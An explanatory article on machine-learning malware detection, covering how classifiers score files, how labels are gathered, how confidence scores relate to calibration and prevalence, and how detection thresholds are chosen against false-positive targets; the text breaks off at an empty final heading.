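# Why machine-learning malware detection is brittle: confidence scores, detection thresholds and robustness to modified files

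## How a malware classifier reaches a verdict

Malware is software that harms the people whose devices run it. Ransomware encrypts files and demands payment, spyware copies passwords, and a worm spreads from machine to machine on its own. Antivirus products try to stop malware before it does damage, and most vendors now advertise both hand-written rules and machine learning, largely because there are too many malicious files for analysts to read. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) cites a count by the security company Kaspersky of 467,000 malicious files a day on average in 2024.

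A malware classifier is a program that learns from files labelled malicious or harmless to give any file a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the file looks more like the malware in the training data. A product that uses the classifier treats a file as malware if its score reaches a chosen value, called the detection threshold. Classifiers often score known malware close to 1, but they can score a modified copy that is just as harmful below the threshold.

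### From arrival to verdict

A Windows program is stored as a Portable Executable (PE) file, which contains a few headers that specify how Windows should load it, a table of sections, and the sections themselves, which hold compiled code, text, images and other data. Vendors keep the design of their malware detectors secret, so outsiders have to infer how they process these files. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) inferred a typical design from public documentation and built a working version. Their version runs the checks that need the least computation first.

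The scanner first checks a program against lists of known files and byte patterns. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 condenses a file into a short string of fixed length. Identical files have identical hashes, and changing a single byte changes the hash. An allowlist holds the hashes of known harmless programs. A blocklist holds signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts have extracted from earlier malware, and one match is enough for a malicious verdict. These checks take hundredths of a second. A signature can catch more files than a hash because many files can share a pattern, but Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that signatures usually miss new malware, even when it does the same thing as earlier malware.

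If nothing matches, the detector extracts features, which are measurements such as the file's size, the system functions it imports and the text it contains. A trained model turns these into a score in a fraction of a second. The design of Ponte and colleagues applies two thresholds to this score. If they were 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a program that scored 0.97 would count as malware, one that scored 0.03 would count as harmless, and one that scored 0.6 would go to a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can run without doing harm. A second model then scores a record of what the program did. The sandbox run and second score take several seconds in total, and the resulting verdict is final, although human analysts usually examine a subset of files afterwards. Depending on the verdict, the product lets the program run or blocks, quarantines or deletes it.

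The arrangement saves a great deal of computing, but Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious file scoring below the lower threshold never reaches the sandbox.

### Reading the file and watching it run

Static analysis examines a file without executing it. Dynamic analysis executes the file and records which files it opens, which servers it contacts and which other processes it starts. Dynamic analysis can observe the behaviour that makes a program malicious, but it is slow and misses some of it. A sandbox run has a time limit and follows only one path through the program, and some malware does nothing malicious when it detects a sandbox.

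Static analysis has a different blind spot. Many malware authors use a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and restores it only in memory, at run time, so static analysis sees little of the original code. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) found off-the-shelf packers or similar protection on 22% of its malware, but no correlation between packing and the accuracy of static classifiers. Eljamal and Hendawi, who sorted files by the randomness of their bytes, found that the problem may instead be false alarms. Among the most random files, which are typically compressed or encrypted, their classifier missed only 0.08% of the malware but flagged 14.24% of the harmless programs. Perhaps the classifier had learned to treat compression or encryption itself as a warning sign, even though plenty of legitimate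 software is compressed too.

Dambra and colleagues also compared the two kinds of analysis on 67,000 malicious files from 670 malware families (groups of malicious programs that share code or origin). Models trained on static features did better than models trained on dynamic ones, and combining the two kinds of features improved results only slightly. Much of the dynamic models' weakness came from behaviour that never appeared in the sandbox.

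Sandboxing also takes much longer than static scoring. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) reports that VirusTotal, a website that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus products, received about a million previously unseen files a day in late 2021. At five seconds each, sandboxing one day's files would occupy a single machine for 58 days, while static scoring at a fifth of a second each would take a little over two. Users also don't want to wait long for a program to open, so static classifiers handle most of the files that the lists do not settle. Researchers attack static classifiers most often, and the rest of the subject is mainly about them.

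### Three designs

The most established design feeds hand-made features to decision trees. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, describe each file with 2,568 numbers. Some come from the headers, others record how often each byte value occurs, whether the file contains any of 76 telling strings or string patterns, whether it carries a digital signature, and what errors a standard parser reports on opening it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on such numbers ("is the file larger than this?", "does it import that function?") that ends in a small positive or negative value. Training adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors left by those before it, and theirs ran for 500 rounds. To score a file, the model adds up the values from all the trees and squeezes the sum s into the range from 0 to 1:

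score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The formula converts a sum of 0 to a score of 0.5, a sum of 4 to about 0.98 and a sum of 7 to about 0.999. A score near 1 therefore means that the tests added up to a large positive total. The formula alone does not guarantee that a file scoring 0.999 has a 99.9% chance of being malicious. That depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

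A neural network can work on a file's raw bytes instead of hand-made features. The best-known example is MalConv, which Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017 for files of up to about two million bytes. MalConv first replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, because the byte value 65 is no closer in meaning to 66 than to 200. It then applies 128 filters to the file in windows of 500 bytes, which makes about 4,000 windows for the longest files. Each filter responds strongly where the bytes match the pattern it has learned. The network computes the score from only the strongest response of each filter, regardless of where in the file it occurred. Discarding the position makes sense for PE files, because a programmer can rearrange their contents almost freely without changing what the program does, but the network then captures little about how distant parts of a file relate to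 each other. Eljamal and Hendawi tried to address this with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, which can relate distant parts of its input. Their main comparison used only the first 50,000 bytes of each file, and using four times as many added less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

The third design starts from the program's structure. In a function call graph, each function is a point, with an arrow to every function it calls. *Better Call Graphs* (Hossain, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argues for using this graph because a small edit to the source code can change the compiled bytes a great deal while barely changing which functions call which. A graph neural network gives each point a starting description, such as its number of instructions, and repeatedly mixes it with those of neighbouring points. It then merges all the descriptions into one summary and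 scores it. *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (2023) lists MalGraph, a Windows detector that adds finer detail with the control flow graph, which maps the possible paths through the code.

Android apps give a classifier features that Windows programs lack. Each app must declare in a manifest file which permissions it wants, such as reading text messages or using the camera. Its code contains calls to Android's programming interface (API calls), and it uses "intents", the messages that apps and their components send to request actions from each other. A typical classifier records each of these as present or absent. Hossain and colleagues mention one dataset, MH-100K, that covers 166 permissions, 24,417 API calls and 250 intents for each of about 102,000 apps. None of these features is malicious in itself. Hossain and colleagues note that sending SIM card details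 over the network used to be a good sign of malware, but harmless apps now do it for two-factor authentication.

### Where the labels come from

All of these designs need labelled training files, and the labels mostly come from VirusTotal. It returns a separate verdict from each of about 70 antivirus products but no overall verdict, so researchers count how many products call a file malicious. They disagree on how many of these votes are enough. Hossain and colleagues require two to label an app malicious, and *MH-1M* (2025), an Android dataset of 1.34 million apps, recommends four. Joyce and colleagues require five, and do not count products with known business ties as separate votes. Of the new files that van Liebergen and colleagues saw in one month, 47% were malicious if one vote was required and 41% if four were. The number required may matter more for recent Android apps, since most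 of the malicious apps from 2022 onward in *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset that spans 2013 to 2025, have low vote counts.

The votes also arrive late. Van Liebergen and colleagues found 600,000 files that no product flagged on first submission but at least four products flagged later. The median delay was 7 days and the mean was 23.8, so a minority took far longer. A training set labeled with the first day's verdicts would have marked all those files as harmless. For this reason, Joyce and colleagues call a file benign only if it still has no detections at least 30 days after its first submission. Most earlier work skipped this precaution. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 papers that relied on VirusTotal and found that 104 had looked at the votes only once.

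Zhu and colleagues had 65 products rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Individual products changed their verdicts constantly, and reversed over half of those changes the next day. Labelling a file as malicious only when a minimum number of products flagged it removed most of this instability, and any cut-off between 2 and 39 gave fairly steady labels. Steady labels can still be wrong, though. Some products' verdicts rise and fall together, so five detections can be weaker evidence than five independent ones. Commercial software also sometimes scrambles its code to deter copying, and so many products flagged harmless programs with scrambled code that no cut-off worked well for them.

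A model can also learn the wrong distinction from correctly labelled files. Researchers have often taken their benign examples from a fresh installation of Windows, and Raff and colleagues report that models trained this way learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign".

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Two rates describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious files that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless files that it flags. Eljamal and Hendawi give the counts for their transformer on 30,233 test files:

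| | Flagged as malware | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 16,966 | 245 | 17,211 |
| Harmless files | 253 | 12,769 | 13,022 |

The TPR is 16,966 / 17,211, or 98.6%, and the FPR is 253 / 13,022, or 1.9%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on prevalence, the share of files that are malicious. But the number of false alarms for each malicious file caught depends heavily on prevalence, and outside a test set malware makes up a much smaller share of files than the 57% here.

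Lowering the threshold raises both rates, because the classifier then flags more malware and more harmless files. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. At one point on their curve, for example, the decision trees of Joyce and colleagues catch 94.48% of malicious files and falsely flag 1% of harmless ones. Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

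The area under the curve can mislead because it covers every threshold, while a product runs at only one. Eljamal and Hendawi compared their transformer with AvastNet, another network that reads raw bytes. AvastNet had a slightly larger area, 99.68% against 99.61%, but at the thresholds in use it missed 46 more malicious files and raised 67 more false alarms.

### Seen before, malicious, or hard to disguise

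People easily take a high detection rate as the answer to three questions that need separate evidence.

A hash can identify a previously seen file almost perfectly, with no learning involved. For a classifier, a file also counts as previously seen if its features match those of a training example. Hossain and colleagues found that existing Android datasets contain many apps that differ in name or packaging but have the same call graph. A classifier that uses only the call graph gives these apps the same score, so testing it on one after training it on another measures how well it remembers its training data.

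Lists of known files can't show whether a new file is malicious, so the classifier has to generalise from its training files. Its true positive rate (TPR) is evidence that it can do this only to the extent that the test files differ from the training files, and even a large test set can be full of close variants of the training files.

Robustness is a classifier's ability to keep flagging malware after an adversary has modified it. An ordinary test set does not measure this, because nobody altered its files to evade that particular classifier. Zhu and colleagues needed malware that no antivirus product had ever scanned, so they put four well-known ransomware programs through commercial code-scrambling tools and got 120 new files. They then ran each file to confirm that it still did its damage. Every file had a new hash, so a list of known malware hashes would have missed them all. A classifier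 might still have caught them, depending on how much the scrambling had changed their features, because its score is based on those features and not on the harm a program does.

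## What a confidence score says and does not say

When a classifier gives a file a score of 0.99, a security product may report that it is "99% confident" the file is malware. A user could take this to mean any of four things:

- Rank: the file scores higher than almost all harmless files, so an analyst should look at it before most others.
- Probability: of all the files that get this score, 99% are malicious.
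- Familiarity: the training data contained many files like this one.
- Resistance to change: somebody would have to alter the file a great deal to bring its score below the detection threshold.

A score can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose a classifier scores every malicious file between 0.95 and 1 and every harmless file between 0.90 and 0.94. It ranks the files perfectly, but its scores can't be read as probabilities that a file is malicious, since a file that scores 0.94 is certain to be harmless. The ranking also doesn't show how unusual a file is or how easily an edit would change its score.

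If 99% of the files in a collection are malicious, a program that scores every file 0.99 without opening any is perfectly calibrated on that collection, but its scores don't distinguish malicious files from benign ones. Editing a file can't lower its score because the program ignores the contents, and this would be equally true if it scored every file 0.6.

Familiarity alone is no better a guide. A program that measured only how closely a file resembles its nearest training example would give high scores to both a new release of a popular text editor and a fresh copy of old spyware. Resistance to change is also a poor guide. A crude detector might give larger files higher scores and flag everything over 100 megabytes. A harmless 50-gigabyte game would then score close to 1, and its publisher would have to delete nearly all of it to reverse the verdict.

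Real classifiers are less absurd than these, and on ordinary files the four properties often occur together. A file with many features typical of malware tends to score high, to be malicious and to resemble the training malware. But the properties can suddenly stop occurring together. In *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) trained DeepDrebin, a neural network that detects Android malware. Its scores on test apps from the same source as the training apps were off by 0.6 percentage points on average. When they disguised 1,100 malicious apps, the network scored practically all of them close to 0.

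A high score can be fragile. Many classifiers, like the decision trees described earlier, add up evidence and convert the sum to a score between 0 and 1, so that a sum of 7 becomes 0.999. If one feature contributes 8 to that sum and the others total −1, removing that feature drops the score to 0.27. Another file might have a lower score of 0.98, from a sum of 4 made up of 40 features that contribute 0.1 each. An adversary would have to remove all 40 to bring that score down to 0.5.

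### Why scores crowd towards 0 and 1

Scores close to 0 and 1 result partly from how classifiers are trained. Classifiers commonly learn by minimising the log loss, a penalty equal to −log(score) for a malicious file and −log(1 − score) for a harmless one. A malicious file with a sum of 2 scores 0.88 and has a penalty of 0.127. The penalty falls to 0.018 at a sum of 4 and 0.0009 at 7, but it never reaches zero. A classifier that gets every training file right can therefore keep reducing the loss by moving all its sums further from zero, without changing any verdict. A neural network can do this by enlarging its final weights, and a set of decision trees by adding more trees.

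The same applies to softmax, the usual output function for classifiers with several categories. Softmax raises e to the power of each category's sum and divides each result by their total, so the outputs add up to 1. With two categories, this is the same as applying the decision trees' formula to the difference between the two sums.

With unlimited data, the log loss is lowest when a model's outputs match the true probabilities. But a training set is finite, and a flexible enough model can learn to classify nearly all of it correctly. The loss on the files it classifies correctly is lowest when their scores are exactly 0 or 1, even if similar new files are sometimes harmless and sometimes malicious.

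Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured how far neural networks' confidence differed from their accuracy. They grouped test examples by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight, to get the expected calibration error. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, this error was 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for an old five-layer design. Most of the image and text classifiers they tried had calibration errors between 4% and 10%, whereas research from 2005 had found the neural networks of the time well calibrated.

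Guo and colleagues also found that a network can get better at choosing a category during training while getting worse at estimating probabilities. In the later stages, the 110-layer network's share of wrong answers on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss, which measures the quality of its probability estimates, got worse. Larger networks and those trained with a weaker penalty on large weights tended to have worse calibration, although the experiments did not establish the cause.

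Not all later networks fit this pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found consistent differences in calibration between families of networks, and some models are underconfident. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers have since found that vision transformers tend to be better calibrated than convolutional networks on familiar data, and that excess parameters are not the only cause of overconfidence. The same paper notes that the expected calibration error tends to understate miscalibration, because grouping the scores hides some of it.

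For malware detectors, the grouping can hide poor calibration. DeepDrebin was right about 99.3% of the test apps and scored most of them near 0 or 1. Those apps dominated the average, which kept its calibration error at 0.006. When Li and colleagues gave every score group equal weight, the error rose to 0.104. A score of 0.6 from this network was therefore much less reliable as a probability than the 0.006 figure suggests, and analysts are most likely to need help with these middle scores.

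### Confidence about unfamiliar files

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, become more certain as files become less like their training data. Each internal unit of a ReLU network leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As a result, the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear formula in each.

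Suppose we multiply all the values of an input x by a growing number α. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, each category's sum changes linearly with α, so the gap between the largest sum and the others keeps widening, and the softmax confidence approaches 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two categories have the same linear formula in that region, and the result holds for almost every starting point.

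The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not directly cover some malware classifiers. An Android classifier that records each permission as present or absent takes only zeros and ones as input, and a network that reads raw bytes takes only 256 possible byte values. The theorem comes closer to describing a network that takes file sizes or counts, which can be far larger than anything in the training data.

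This kind of overconfidence also depends on the model's design. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which compute their output from an input's closeness to stored examples, approach equal confidence in all categories far from the training data, which means a score of 0.5 when there are two categories. With decision trees, increasing a value beyond the last cut-off that any of the trees tests leaves the score unchanged, and that score may well be close to 1.

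Li and colleagues trained their detectors on the Drebin dataset and then tested them on unfamiliar apps from another collection, VirusShare. DeepDrebin's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.0%, and its calibration error rose from 0.006 to 0.359. Many scores were still so close to 0 or 1 that the standard measure of uncertainty came out as zero. A version of the network that draws its weights from probability distributions and averages ten predictions did better, with 82.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.210, which means its scores were still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

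The poor calibration reflects a change in the prevalence of malware as well as unfamiliar apps. Malware made up about 12% of the Drebin apps but 97% of the VirusShare ones, and such a change can by itself make a well-calibrated score badly misleading, even if the apps themselves look the same. It can't be the whole explanation here, because DeepDrebin also missed more of the malware, with the miss rate rising from 3.9% on Drebin to about 37% on VirusShare, as its accuracy figures imply.

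### From a score to the probability of malice

Let q be the prevalence, p(s|m) the relative frequency of the score s among malicious files, and p(s|b) its relative frequency among harmless (benign) ones. Here s stands for the score itself, not for the sum behind it. Out of a large number N of files, roughly N × q × p(s|m) are malicious and have a score around s, and N × (1 − q) × p(s|b) are harmless and have a score around s. The probability that a file with this score is malicious is the first number divided by the sum of both:

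P(m|s) = p(s|m) q / [p(s|m) q + p(s|b) (1 − q)]

This is Bayes' rule, which is often easier to use with odds. The odds that a file is malicious after scoring equal the odds before scoring, q / (1 − q), multiplied by the ratio p(s|m) / p(s|b). Suppose that a score of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. The odds were 1 to 1 before scoring and are now 99 to 1, so this score is 99 times as common among malware as among harmless files. On a network with 80 harmless files for each malicious one, the same score from the same classifier gives odds of 99 to 80, a probability of 55%. With 10,000 harmless files for each malicious one, the probability is 1%.

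In *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*, Saxe and Berlin (2015) built this calculation into a detector for the security company Invincea. Their data contained 350,016 malicious and 81,910 harmless programs, so malware made up 81% of it, far more than on any normal company network. They therefore converted the neural network's raw output into a "threat score", which is P(m|s) from the formula above, before showing it to customers.

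To do this, they needed p(s|m) and p(s|b). They had no reason to expect the scores to follow a bell curve or any other known shape, so they estimated both frequencies by smoothing the observed test scores over a narrow window of 0.01. They reflected the scores back at 0 and 1, because smoothing would otherwise spread some of the frequency to impossible values outside that range. They set q according to how much malware they believed a customer's network contained. The same program, with the same raw score, could therefore have a high threat score at one company and a low one at another.

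The approach estimates the right quantity, but its inputs are uncertain. Nobody knows exactly how common malware is on a customer's network, and Saxe and Berlin describe their figure as a qualitative assumption. High scores are also rare among harmless files, so p(s|b) is hard to estimate for high scores, where it matters most. At an FPR of 0.1%, only about 82 of their 81,910 harmless programs score above the threshold. The frequencies also describe only the files in the test data, not future malware or files that somebody has modified to lower their scores.

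The same reasoning gives the share of alerts that are right, if we replace p(s|m) with the TPR and p(s|b) with the FPR. Saxe and Berlin measured a TPR of 95.2% at an FPR of 0.1%. Rounding the TPR to 95%, this is what happens with 1,000 malicious files and different numbers of harmless ones:

| Harmless files per malicious file | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
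|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 80 | 950 | 80 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 950 | 10,000 | 9% |

In the last row, the detector catches 95% of the malware and flags one harmless file in a thousand, yet more than nine in ten alerts are false. Catching the remaining 5% would leave the share of correct alerts at about 9%. Cutting the FPR to 0.01% would raise that share to 49%, which is one reason vendors choose thresholds with very low FPRs.

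These numbers are plausible. Saxe and Berlin observed about five previously unseen programs per computer per day on their customers' networks. For 1,000 computers, that is 5,000 new programs and about five false alarms a day. If one new program in 10,000 were malicious, a malicious program would appear on these computers about every two days. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) reports that incident-response teams often face "false positive rates" above 50%. This presumably means that more than half of their alerts are false, since a tool that flagged half of all harmless files would be unusable.

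### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration converts a classifier's scores into better probabilities without retraining it. It needs labelled files that the classifier did not train on. Platt scaling multiplies the sum behind each score by one number and adds another, choosing both to fit those files. Temperature scaling, a simpler version, divides the sum by a single number T. With T = 2, a sum of 7 becomes 3.5, and the score falls from 0.999 to 0.97. Isotonic regression fits a step function that maps scores to probabilities and never decreases as the scores rise.

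Such simple corrections can work very well. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of the 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tested from 16.5% to 1.3%. Recalibration can also correct for a known change in prevalence. The score of 0.99 in the example above corresponds to a sum of 4.6. To adjust from equal numbers of harmless and malicious files to 10,000 harmless files per malicious one, we subtract the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.2, from the sum. The result is −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1%, the same as Bayes' rule gives.

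The correction is reliable only for files like those used to fit it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), a study of recent neural networks, found that recalibration helps a great deal on familiar data, helps less as the data change, and in extreme cases makes calibration worse. Temperature scaling did not improve DeepDrebin's calibration on the VirusShare apps, where the calibration error was 0.359 without it and 0.363 with it.

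Even perfect calibration is a property of scores across many files, but an analyst has to decide about one file at a time. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a well-calibrated model may assign the same 70% confidence to an easy example and a hard one. A calibrated model can also be confident and wrong. If 10,000 files have a calibrated score of 0.99, about 100 of them are harmless, and the score doesn't show which ones.

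The usual recalibration methods cannot correct the order in which a detector ranks files. Suppose a harmless installer scores 0.98 and a new piece of spyware scores 0.90. Recalibration might lower these to 0.30 and 0.10, but a conversion that never decreases as the score rises can't put the spyware above the installer. Any threshold that catches the spyware still flags the installer too. Recalibration therefore doesn't improve the ROC curve, and the detector catches no more malware at a given FPR than before. Saxe and Berlin's conversion could in principle reverse the order of some files, because its estimated frequencies don't have to rise steadily with the score. But it uses only the score, so two files with the same raw score always get the same threat score.

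*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines what this means for classifiers that can abstain, that is, withhold a verdict when their confidence is too low. For example, a classifier might be right about 950 of 1,000 files and be allowed to abstain on 50. If it had less confidence in every wrong verdict than in any right one, it would abstain on the 50 errors, and all its remaining verdicts would be right. If 20 of the errors have high confidence instead, it abstains on only 30 errors, along with 20 files it had right. Of the 950 verdicts it gives, 930 are correct, or 97.9%. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall of 2.1 percentage points the selective-classification gap.

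They proved that this gap is at most the sum of several sources of error: inherently ambiguous examples, a model that is too simple, confidence scores that put examples in the wrong order, a small test set, imperfect training and changes in the data. Converting the scores in a way that preserves their order leaves the same 950 files above the cut-off, so it cannot reduce the gap, however much it improves the probabilities.

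Earlier studies disagreed on whether calibration helps a classifier to abstain, and the answer depends partly on the number of categories. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, can't change how examples rank by confidence when there are only two categories, as in malware detection. It can change the ranking of a few examples when there are three or more, because it affects their less likely categories differently.

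Rabanser and Papernot's experiments match the theory. They trained three image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of all three but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because their predictions differ on some images and the average can rank those images lower. Rabanser and Papernot found the same contrast in a language model that answered multiple-choice questions.

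The argument about ordering applies to any classifier, although none of these experiments used malware. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) found an Android detector whose errors were concentrated where its confidence was high, a kind of fault that recalibration does not fix. Correcting it requires information that the score does not contain, such as other features or a second model that makes different mistakes. Adding more models of the same kind may not be enough. Li and colleagues found that averaging ten DeepDrebin networks gave 61.8% accuracy on the VirusShare apps, slightly below the 64.0% of a single network, although averaging improved the other three detectors they tried.

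## How a detection threshold is chosen

The detection threshold is the score at which a product treats a file as malware. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.5, the middle of the scale, gives the fewest mistakes. But minimizing mistakes makes sense only if a missed piece of malware and a false alarm do equal harm. The Android detector in *Don't Trust Us* (2026) missed about a third of the malware at a threshold of 0.5. A tuned version with a threshold of −0.215 (its scores can be negative) missed 16%, but 85% of its alerts were correct, down from 93%.

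Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms do, so antivirus companies usually start by setting the highest FPR they can tolerate. They then choose the lowest threshold that stays within that limit and accept the resulting TPR.

### Why false alarms come first

A target for the TPR alone would be easy to meet, since a detector that flags every file catches all the malware. The antivirus tester AV-Comparatives notes in its *False Alarm Test* (2026) that a high malware score takes no effort if a vendor accepts false alarms. Vendors can't accept many, because malware is rare on an ordinary network. In practice they want an FPR of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less.

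The FPR is also easier to measure than the TPR because it requires only harmless data, which are plentiful and change more slowly than attacks. Konstantin Berlin, who built the Invincea threat score with Saxe, now works at Cisco on a method that ignores the probability that an input is malicious. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, argues that this probability depends on how common attacks are and what they look like, and attackers keep changing both.

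The tolerable FPR depends on how many files the detector checks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that looks for malware in packages, the ready-made components that programmers download. At an FPR of 0.1%, it gave the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, about two false alarms a day. A company that checked only the packages its own programmers used could set a target FPR of 10%, where the detector catches 90% of malicious packages. The company got 1.24 false alarms a day, which a security engineer reviewed in a few minutes.

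### From a target to a cut-off

Suppose a vendor wants an FPR of 0.1% and has set aside 100,000 harmless files that the classifier never trained on. The vendor scores them all, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold at the 100th. Exactly 100 files, or 0.1%, reach the threshold, unless the 101st has the same score. Such ties are a problem when many scores are close to 1. On a set of card payments, Berlin found that the scores of boosted decision trees clustered so tightly that FPRs much below 0.1% were unattainable.

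The harmless files used to set the threshold must be new to the classifier, because training lowers the scores of the harmless files it uses. A threshold based on the training files would be too low, and the product would raise more false alarms than the vendor intended.

The vendor then keeps the threshold fixed and applies it to later files. The realised FPR is the share of harmless files among them that the detector flags. It can differ from the target because the original 100,000 files were, by chance, unrepresentative, or because harmless software has changed since.

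Alanazi and Alsiyat (2026), in *MalBERT-Temporal*, followed this procedure with three Windows classifiers. They trained each on files from before 2020 and chose the threshold that came closest to an FPR of 0.1% on held-out files from the same period. They then left it unchanged for files from January to September 2020:

| Classifier | Threshold | Realised FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.9795 | 0.138% | 95.9% |
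| Convolutional network | 0.4358 | 3.388% | 88.4% |
| Random forest | 0.9052 | 0.000% | 50.7% |

The convolutional network, which looks for local patterns as MalConv does, flagged 34 times as many harmless files as intended. The threshold for the random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, was far too strict. The forest raised no false alarms on 45,809 harmless files but missed half the malware. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have caught 91% of the malware at an FPR of 0.454%.

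The held-out set contained only about 5,500 harmless files, so the five or six highest-scoring ones determined each threshold. With so few files, chance could easily double the FPR, but it can hardly explain 3.388%. The harmless files from 2020 probably differed from the older ones in ways that raised the convolutional network's scores.

The transformer's monthly FPR also varied widely around its average. It was 0.44% in January and 0.92% in February, but never more than 0.04% in a later month. By the monthly counts, 60 of its 63 false alarms came in the first two months. The FPR was highest soon after the training period, so the classifier's growing age can't be the reason for the high rates.

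The realised FPR can also be lower than the target. None of the packages at the company that chose a 10% target was malicious, so the detector's accuracy of 97.12% there implies a realised FPR of 2.9%. The company could have lowered the threshold to catch more attacks without exceeding the false-positive rate it had accepted.

When the later data resemble the earlier data, the procedure works well. Berlin set thresholds on 59,706 legitimate card payments and tested them on 139,315 others from the same dataset. A target of 0.1% gave an actual FPR of 0.1005%, and a target of 0.01% gave 0.0093%. But he divided the payments at random, which removes any change over time between the two sets, and fraud detection may not behave like malware detection.

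### Choosing the threshold on the test set

For years, malware researchers did not fix the threshold before testing. They drew the ROC curve for their test files and read off the TPR at, say, an FPR of 0.1%. Picking the threshold at that point requires already knowing which test files are harmless. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues criticised this practice in 2021 in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*. Every earlier malware study they knew of had either followed it or not explained how the threshold was chosen.

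They measured the error from this shortcut by choosing thresholds on separate validation files and comparing the results. They used EMBER2018, which has 200,000 test files, and SOREL-20M, a collection from the security company Sophos that has 4.2 million test files. For some models and data, the error was more than 30% of the TPR, which would be more than 18 percentage points for a detector with a TPR of 60%. The error generally grew as the FPR fell, and it also grew when they used fewer validation files.

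Their Sophos results show how much detection a strict target can cost. Each detector in this table averages the scores of five models of the same design:

| Target FPR | Trees: TPR | Trees: realised FPR | Neural network: TPR | Neural network: realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.6% | 1.18% | 97.8% | 0.87% |
| 0.1% | 52.6% | 0.149% | 94.4% | 0.097% |
| 0.01% | 23.0% | 0.0043% | 90.2% | 0.0089% |
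| 0.001% | 9.9% | 0.0004% | 80.2% | 0.0004% |

At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the trees are the weaker detector but still catch four-fifths of the malware. At 0.001% they are nearly useless, while the neural network still catches four-fifths. The areas under their ROC curves, 98.41% for the trees and 99.83% for the network, barely reflect this difference. A strict threshold also makes evasion easier, because a modified file's score doesn't have to drop as much to fall below it.

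Nguyen and colleagues had aimed for nine-tenths of each target to leave a safety margin, and the trees still exceeded two of the four. To compare detectors that overshoot by different amounts, they subtracted a penalty from the TPR:

C = TPR − max(realised FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR

A detector with a TPR of 90% and a realised FPR of 0.11% has a C of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if the target was 0.1%, because the overshoot is a tenth of the target. If the target was 0.01%, the overshoot is ten times the target, and C is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. In the table, the trees' overshoot at the 0.1% target reduces their C from 0.53 to 0.03.

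The penalty can make C negative, so a detector that never flags anything, which has a C of 0, can score higher than one that does flag files. This happened with one of the models on EMBER2018, and Nguyen and colleagues conceded that the best-scoring version was equivalent to having no antivirus program.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that averaging several models helps most at strict thresholds. Earlier researchers had usually combined different kinds of models, which can make a scanner too slow. Nguyen and colleagues instead combined models that differed only in their random starting points. The median gain in accuracy was 0.6%, but the area under the part of the ROC curve below an FPR of 0.1% grew by 11%. On the Sophos data, the best TPR at an FPR of 0.001% rose from 69% with previous methods to 80%. This may be because a few harmless files with unusually high scores determine a strict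 threshold. If only one of the five networks gives such a file a very high score, the average is lower, which lowers the threshold.

Adjusting each score for the models' uncertainty added less. It raised the neural network's TPR at the strictest target from 80.2% to at most 80.5%. The trees gained more. With one version of the adjustment, their actual FPR at the 0.1% target fell from 0.149% to 0.097%, and they detected slightly more malware.

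### How many harmless files a target needs

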